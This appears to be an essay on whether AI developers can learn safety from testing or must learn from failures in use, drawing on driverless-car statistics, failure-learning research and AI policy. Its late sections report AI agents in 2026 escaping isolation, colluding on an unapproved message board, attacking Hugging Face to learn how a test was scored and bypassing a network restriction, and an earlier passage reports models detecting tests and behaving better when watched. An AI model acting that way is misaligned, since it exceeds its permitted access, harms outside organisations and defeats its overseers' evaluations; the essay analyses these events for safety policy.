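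His September plan had three steps, none of which involved halting training. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei's case for delay depends on learning from failure. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, so an extra year or two could teach researchers a great deal before models become critically dangerous. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that studying a model too weak to take over still can't show what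 a stronger one would do.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models it found unsafe, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January.

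The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests that Amodei thinks a company could do much more if its rivals had to do the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. He thinks companies have limited evaluators' access partly to protect trade secrets, and he wants Anthropic to explain how the tests and audits would be enforced. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, rejects merely slowing down and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

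### What a small trial can miss

A trial can be so small that it reveals very little. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. If people then use the system ten million times a day, the fault will appear about a hundred times a day.

Some faults develop only once a technology is widely used. Houseflies in Sweden had become resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there, and by the mid-1970s more than 300 species of insects and related pests could survive at least one pesticide. Resistance develops faster when farmers spray more often and use chemicals that last longer. A careful trial on a few farms could have shown that DDT killed flies and harmed nobody nearby, but it would not have detected resistance that had yet to develop. AI systems may have similar problems if criminals adapt to them or if many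 companies come to depend on the same model.

Starting with trusted testers is safer because they are unlikely to misuse a system, but for the same reason they reveal less about how others might misuse it. OpenAI did not learn that people would use GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products until it gave access to people who wanted to do so.

Developers can reduce these problems by expanding in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and by looking for different faults at each step. Each step also has to last long enough for harms to appear. If a harm takes a year to appear and a company lets in more users every month, the company will have expanded twelve times before it notices the harm. Morone and Woodhouse's other strategies are most useful here, because protection and caution can limit a failure that no trial has revealed.

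### Competition

The Wrights' caution helped them beat Langley, since an aircraft that nobody could steer was useless. AI companies sometimes have the same incentive to be cautious. Altman said that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users. But isolated networks and waiting periods mostly delay a company without making its product more attractive.

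*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead could take two six-week delays like Anthropic's before a rival that never paused caught up. Anthropic also went public on 19 November, and its new shareholders may be less patient with delays.

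Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched his commitment to embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. However, letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

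OpenAI seems to agree that companies can't bear such burdens alone for long. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems may become before developers have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model. OpenAI called for common standards partly because its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

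In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei too says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, so the two disagree less about the need for laws than about how much influence Amodei should have over them.

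A law that bound only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up, and Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while also seeking its cooperation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a slowdown was not going to happen. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though each government would hear about the other's failures only after they happened.

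## Whether testing before release can replace failure in use

Waiting periods and safety cases give developers time and reason to test, but they prevent harm only if tests can find the failures that would otherwise appear in use. Researchers have studied this question quantitatively for driverless cars, because a car's task is clear and governments already record how many people human drivers kill.

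### How far a fleet would have to drive

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*nF*) when *F* is small. The test should be long enough that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing it without killing anyone:

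e^(−*nF*) = 0.05, so *nF* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*F*.

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

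Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If they cause 20 per cent fewer deaths, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this needs about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. If they cause 5 per cent fewer, it needs 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so detecting a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries takes only 161 million miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

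*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use that approximation, and a test of 11 billion miles would involve about a hundred deaths, enough for the approximation to be fairly accurate.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't prove driverless cars safe before release, and that some uncertainty will probably remain even after simulations and other tests. A regulator who applied Wildavsky's "trial without error" literally would therefore never approve one. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

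However, their result is about proving a death rate, which is much harder than finding a fault. One run at a dummy on a test track can show that a car doesn't brake for pedestrians, however many miles its fleet has driven. Their result also doesn't imply that harm is necessary. Proving a low death rate requires driving a great many miles on the road, but the best evidence is that nobody dies in those miles.

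### What waiting would cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated how many people would die while regulators waited for better cars. Their model projects American road deaths from factors such as how quickly driverless cars improve, how quickly people switch to them and how much safer ordinary cars become. They ran it for 500 possible futures, and compared releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

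RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

- Early release: people can buy cars that are 10 per cent safer in 2020. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- Late release: regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. People trust them more, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

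Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves modeled. Over the short term it did so "in nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. But the cars in these two scenarios become nearly perfect only five years apart, in 2035 and 2040. Most of the extra lives are probably saved because the cars start replacing human drivers twenty years sooner. The result is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but less support for the claim that people must learn from failures.

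It also depends on the cars being 10 per cent safer on the day they go on sale. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,000 years for their hundred cars. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator who wanted to release cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers would have to guess when that was, and if the guess was wrong, the early cars would add to the deaths.

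Public reaction could matter just as much. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, so she thought the right time for release probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the study. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an interactive version of the model, describes the forces behind its projections as "deeply uncertain", and nobody could in fact buy such a car in 2020.

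### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

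The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had set it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, and by then it could not. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

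The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

Uber already had the information it needed to find the fault. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even trained the operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians, but it did not prepare the software for it. Driving more miles does not automatically produce learning, because somebody has to notice what happens during those miles and act on it.

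After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalkers, keep an object's history when its classification changed, and brake immediately in an emergency. It also turned Volvo's braking back on and restored the second operator. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the simulated car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. On a test track, the British organisation Thatcham Research drove an ordinary Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

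Uber could have run both tests before anyone died. As with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and its wind-tunnel models, the failure mostly made people act on something they could have learned beforehand. Arizona hadn't made Uber act sooner, because it let companies test driverless cars with an operator aboard without first applying or showing how they would manage the risks.

### Cruise in San Francisco

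A failure at Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, would have been harder to predict. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

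Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor crash. To find this fault in advance, a tester would have had to imagine both a person trapped under the car and the software misjudging how she got there. The Cruise crash is therefore better evidence than the Uber crash that use can reveal faults nobody has thought to test for. The lesson was also easy to apply, since Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

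Cruise had little time to benefit. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of failing to disclose the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Kalra had feared that a backlash would stop the whole industry, but the backlash was largely confined to Cruise, and Cruise's main rival kept expanding.

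### Waymo's expansion

That rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and gradually added other cities. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) examined the first 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or only about three crashes in total. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

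By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

At its current pace, Waymo's fleet would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026. But their calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and they weren't. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. So the evidence about deaths is still weak, although the evidence about serious injuries is strong. Waymo could collect most of this evidence only after it had begun selling rides.

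Waymo made these comparisons itself, and Kusano and colleagues are its employees. It publishes its mileage and crash details so that outsiders can check them, and it must report crashes to federal regulators. But Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The results also depend on the human benchmark, because crash rates differ between city streets, motorways and country roads, and people don't report every minor crash.

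Safety figures for a single city can be inconclusive because serious crashes are rare. Waymo reports that its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.2. Cars no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30 per cent of the time (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30). The reductions in Atlanta of 94 per cent in airbag crashes and 86 per cent in injury crashes are better evidence because those crashes are more common.

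The improvement also varies by type of crash. In figures up to December 2025, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 44 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, probably because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo has also learned from failures that its tests missed. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted its path. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software across its fleet. In 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and some still did so after a first software fix. No child was hurt, partly through luck.

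Three companies are too few to show which practices caused their different outcomes. But Waymo's record shows that a developer can learn a lot from use while its cars do much less harm than the drivers they replace.

### How far the comparison carries

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because one mile in Phoenix is a reasonable guide to the next. A general AI system has no equivalent unit. A developer can learn almost nothing from a million recipe requests about how a model will advise someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage, and users keep finding new things to ask. The 3/*F* rule still works for any one task, but only if the test cases resemble real requests.

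AI systems also lack an agreed human baseline. For driving, society already accepts a known number of deaths, however reluctantly. A model that gives medical advice might be compared with a doctor, a web search or no advice at all, and whether it is judged safe enough would depend on which comparison is used. An agent that can work on thousands of computers at once has no close human counterpart.

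Systems whose accidents could kill more people also need more testing. Even a terrible car crash usually kills only a few people, and a regulator can then take the fleet off the road. If each accident killed 10,000 people, accidents would have to be 10,000 times rarer to keep expected deaths at the human rate. The test would then grow from 275 million miles to 2.75 trillion, nearly as far as Americans drive in a year. If an accident would be irreversible for humanity, no practical number of successful trials could give enough assurance, so developers would need to understand why the system was safe.

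AI is easier to test than cars in that computers can quickly generate many test conversations without anyone getting hurt. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model makes a certain mistake in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations without that mistake. The difficulty is making the conversations realistic and recognising the mistake when it occurs.

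### Tests that imitate use

Some developers now simulate deployment before a release. They take records of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Then they check how often it does something wrong. This should predict the frequency of common faults better than tests with invented questions, because the requests come from real people. A simulation that checked for flattery might well have shown that the GPT-4o update of 2025 was too flattering.

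Simulated deployment still depends on real use, because its records come from people using the previous model. Those records also leave out what people will try only once a model can do more. Testing an agent this way is harder, since the developer has to imitate the websites, files and people the agent would encounter over a long task. OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 misbehaved in ways that tests built for shorter tasks had missed. Even so, developers can usually turn a failure they have seen into a test for every later model, as Uber did with its simulation of the Tempe crash.

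All of these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption failed in De Havilland's fatigue test on the Comet because an earlier test had accidentally strengthened the cabin section. It can also fail when an AI model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have found that some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and that some behave worse when researchers suppress the internal signals associated with that suspicion.

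Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000. If it behaved the same way in tests, 3,000 test tasks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If it recognises nine-tenths of the tests and behaves well in those, only 300 can expose the fault, and the chance falls to about 26 per cent. If it recognises every test, running more won't help. Replaying real conversations should help, since they contain fewer signs of a test, but a model might still recognise that a simulated website or file system isn't real.

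A similar problem arose with cars when Volkswagen programmed its diesels to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The cars passed in the laboratory for years. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI developer might similarly monitor a model while a small group uses it for real work.

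## Whether organisations learn from their failures

A developer who monitors a model in limited use will see some failures. Those failures lead to improvements only if somebody traces them to a cause and tells people who can act, and if the organisation retains the lesson after those people leave. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, but the company did not prepare its software for them until one of its cars had killed somebody. Studies measuring how well people and organisations learn from failure, most of them outside AI, have produced conflicting results.

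### Rockets and surgeons

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how much organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned from their earlier failures and from their earlier successes. Failures in this industry are fairly common and easy to tell apart from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail again, while earlier successes brought no similar gain.

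Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held for five years, they would keep 56 per cent of the knowledge from failure and less than 1 per cent of the knowledge from success.

Organisations learned less from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2002 foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission went ahead and NASA barely investigated. The following year, foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) also argues that organisations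 find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Desai recommends studying small failures and near misses before a large failure happens, though he does not advise anyone to seek out failure (University of Colorado Denver, 2010: *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*).

Surgeons seem to respond to failure quite differently. KC, Staats and Gino, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years as they took up a new kind of heart bypass, done while the heart is still beating. They analysed 6,516 operations, counting each as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. They allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

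For each patient a surgeon had already lost, the odds that the next one would die were about 19 per cent higher (e^0.1709 ≈ 1.19). For each earlier success, the odds were about 0.7 per cent lower. For each patient lost by a colleague at the same hospital, the odds that the surgeon's next patient would die were about 3.5 per cent lower, but colleagues' successes made no measurable difference. The result for colleagues' failures is weaker than the others because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

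KC and colleagues attribute this to how people assign blame. A surgeon who loses a patient may blame bad luck or the patient's poor health, but will assume that a colleague's patient died because of something the colleague did. Surgeons seemed to learn more from their own failures when they had more successes behind them, perhaps because they felt less threatened or had a better idea of where to look. But the data contain only operations and deaths, not what surgeons thought about them. A surgeon whose skill was declining for some other reason would also lose more patients over time.

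### Learning that appears in random numbers

Both studies predict each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this common method can indicate learning where there is none. The paper applies the method to 1,000 simulated data sets, each containing 1,000 attempts, in which every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In most of the data sets, past failures appeared to make later ones less likely, and the effect was statistically significant.

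We can see why by grouping the invented attempts by how many failures came before them. The attempts with exactly two earlier failures, for example, are a run of successes followed by the third failure, since any later attempt has at least three failures before it. The failure comes last in each group, when the count of past successes is highest. The calculation therefore estimates that past successes make failure more likely. To fit the data as a whole, it must then estimate that past failures make failure less likely.

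The paper then applies the method to 41,704 real liver transplants at 99 American centres. Centres appeared to become safer after deaths, but the effect was about twice as large when a computer assigned the deaths at random. A sounder test used more than 111,000 transplants to check whether a death within a day of surgery changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. The risk rose from a little over 1 per cent to nearly 2, though with a wide margin of error. Deaths further back had no clear effect. But the test covers only the next ten transplants, so it would miss improvements at a hospital that took a year to revise its procedures.

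The liver study makes Madsen and Desai's figures of 89 and 34 per cent look much less secure, but it did not reanalyse their data and so does not refute them. KC and colleagues' results on surgeons' own failures are more secure, because the flaw makes past failures look helpful and they found the opposite. Their significance tests may still be unreliable.

Researchers who watch organisations at work are also less optimistic than Madsen and Desai. Amy Edmondson asks executives what share of their organisation's failures really deserve blame, and they usually say 2 to 5 per cent. When she asks what share are treated as blameworthy, they say 70 to 90 per cent. She concludes that many failures go unreported and their lessons are lost.

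### Being told that one is wrong

In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether people learn from failure when the lesson is easy to work out. Across five studies, 1,674 participants answered questions with only two possible answers, so hearing that an answer was wrong revealed the right one. In one version, people guessed which of two symbols in an invented script stood for an animal, heard whether they were correct, and later had to say which symbol stood for a lifeless object.

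Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded from their experiments that people stop paying attention when they fail, because failure threatens their self-regard. Participants who were told they had failed learned less than those told they had succeeded, even when they could earn money by learning. They also remembered fewer of their own answers. But participants learned as much from other people's failures as from their successes.

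A simpler explanation may be that some participants ignore the feedback and stay consistent with their first guess. Suppose a participant picks the left-hand symbol as the animal and later picks the right-hand one as the object. She scores a point if her first guess was right and none if it was wrong, though she has learned nothing from the feedback in either case. If half of each group learn from the feedback and the other half behave like her, the group told they were right will score 100 per cent and the group told they were wrong will score 50 per cent, although both learned equally well.

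*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* makes this objection and reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving participants any feedback. The *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"* argues that people in the original task had no reason to stick to their first guess once they had learned more. This is true of people who were paying attention, but the objection is about those who weren't.

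The effect is easy to reproduce. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reproduced it in two experiments with 520 people in total. It disappeared when the researchers told participants that they would start with $2.00 and lose 50 cents for each wrong answer, although the payments were the same as before. When they told people the correct answer, the gap between the groups shrank by more than half, but this change could have been due to chance. Six further experiments in *Learning from failure* (2024) found the same effect whether the failure feedback referred to "your answer" or "the answer". If hurt pride were the only cause, one might expect the impersonal wording to help more.

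People also expect failure to teach more than it does. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2024) reports 11 studies of this, some of which are described in Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024). Participants guessed that 58 per cent of law graduates who failed the bar exam would pass on their second attempt, but only 35 per cent do. Oncology nurses predicted that 86 per cent of their colleagues would learn from getting a quiz question wrong. When other nurses retook the quiz, about half of those who had been wrong answered correctly, about as many as would have done so by guessing between the two options.

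This overconfidence affects what people will pay for. When participants learned that only 9 per cent of people new to recovery from opioid addiction avoid relapse in the first year, they became more willing to fund programmes that help people recover. Similarly, a company that thinks it will learn from failure automatically will see little reason to pay investigators.

### What reconciles the results

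Part of the disagreement comes from comparing failure with different things. Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, reviews the evidence and concludes that people learn less from failing than from succeeding, but more from trying and failing than from reading the question and its answer. So an engineer who says she learned more from a failed prototype than from a textbook may well be right, even if she would have learned more from a successful prototype.

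Fishbach distinguishes two obstacles to learning from failure. Failure is unpleasant to think about, and it takes more reasoning than success because a person has to work out what went wrong and what would have been right. She illustrates the second obstacle with a game in which three boxes hold a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players may ask where the small gain is or where the loss is. Players who locate and avoid the loss make 50 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for those who locate and avoid the small gain. About a third of players still ask about the small gain, even though they haven't failed yet and have no pride to protect.

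An organisation can overcome both obstacles by having people who did not cause a failure investigate it. Outside investigators have less pride at stake and more time to reason, and they can tell everyone else the correct answer. In the Comet inquiry, de Havilland's designers trusted their own fatigue test even after the first crash, and Arnold Hall's staff at Farnborough tested a whole cabin in a tank. Outside investigation may be why organisations sometimes learn from disasters that their members would rather not think about. It may also explain why they learn so little from near misses, since a company rarely appoints an investigator when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

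### Forgetting

People may forget even a well-investigated failure. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major metal bridges had collapsed about every 30 years: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Two more, at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne, fell during construction in 1970.

Each disaster from the Dee to Tacoma Narrows involved a different type of bridge. Sibly and Walker thought that engineers would build a type successfully for years, forget the assumptions behind its design method, and then extend the method to a bridge where those assumptions no longer held. For example, the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design, but all but admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. Sibly and Walker suggested that a communication gap between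 generations of engineers might explain the 30-year interval between disasters, but acknowledged that the interval might be coincidence.

Henry Petroski took up the idea and added that long success makes engineers complacent. In 1993 he predicted another major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. Engineers were building these bridges longer and longer, and the cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly.

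No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by the time Petroski returned to the subject in American Scientist (2004). He instead counted two new footbridges that had swayed sideways under crowds, one in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. Their designers had allowed for people's weight but not for the sideways push of walking. When the bridges moved, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. This resembles the pattern Sibly described quite closely, except that neither bridge collapsed. After a motorway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that this "might still be in the range". The prediction could hardly have been wrong if a swaying footbridge and a collapse seven years late both count.

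The original pattern is weaker than it looks, because Sibly chose his cases from a much larger number of bridge failures, looking for one particular kind. Anyone who can choose from a long list has a good chance of finding a few that are evenly spaced. The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If collapses came at random, at the same average rate, four gaps in a row would fall within five years of one another only about once in 300 times, but this calculation assumes that someone had decided beforehand which collapses to count.

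There is better evidence that engineers forget past failures than that major failures follow a 30-year cycle. After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, for example, Finch reviewed earlier bridge failures that had been forgotten. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, Petroski expects such failures to continue, with the next perhaps around 2030, because better theory does not prevent complacency. He also mentions that some engineers think a world without structural failures would be wasting money on overly cautious designs. That is a reason to accept some risk of failure, but not failures caused by forgetting what engineers already knew.

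AI companies can guard against forgetting by turning each failure into an automatic test that they run on every later model. Such a test remains when staff leave, but it can become outdated as conditions change. OpenAI found this when its evaluations for short tasks did not reveal what a long-running model would do.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into systems that their developers had not meant them to access. These failures happened close together, so they give some idea of whether companies learned from one before the next.

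OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August, after an independent investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was being scored. OpenAI therefore had plenty of evidence in its own systems before it acted.

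On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Hugging Face attack was in one sense a repeat, because the company's long-running model had already worked around restrictions during internal use. OpenAI therefore probably knew about this tendency before the attack.

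On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first more than three months earlier, in April. Anthropic may have checked its old records because of what had happened to OpenAI. That would fit the finding that people learn from others' failures, but the timing alone can't prove that this was the reason. The company stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which counts as a failure to learn only if it happened after those changes. The disclosure date doesn't show whether it did. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

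News of another incident took even longer to reach the people affected. It happened in June and involved an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, but the government did not receive a report until September. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. A delay of about three months could mean that a company noticed the incident late or that it reported it late, and better monitoring would help only with the first problem.

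On 20 September, a little over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent got past a network restriction and used its access to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run in which this happened and had published an account by 25 September. News reports differ on why the company also began a wider 11-day pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the 20 September incident, and the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites.

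OpenAI seems to have become quicker at noticing and reporting incidents between July and September, and the later incident was much less harmful. But it still wasn't good enough at containment, which it should have learned most about from the July attack. Narayanan and Kapoor think that known methods of control would have prevented that attack, so the company probably didn't lack the knowledge to prevent it. The stronger controls it described in November came after all these incidents, so the incidents can't show whether those controls work. The number of incidents also doesn't show which company is learning, because a company that monitors its agents badly would record fewer incidents than one that monitors them well.

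### How lessons reach other companies

A company can learn from a rival's failure only if it hears about it. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

Two years later the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a selfish reason to report the kind of mistake Edmondson's executives would have punished.

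After a crash, the NTSB investigates independently of the airline and the regulator, then publishes its findings. Desai cites aviation as an industry that has learned from failure, partly because older airlines have fewer accidents. Older airlines may have fewer accidents only because those that learned badly went out of business early, but the reporting system does at least address the problem that the 1974 crash exposed.

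California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer that takes three months to notice a breach can still report it on time.

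The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

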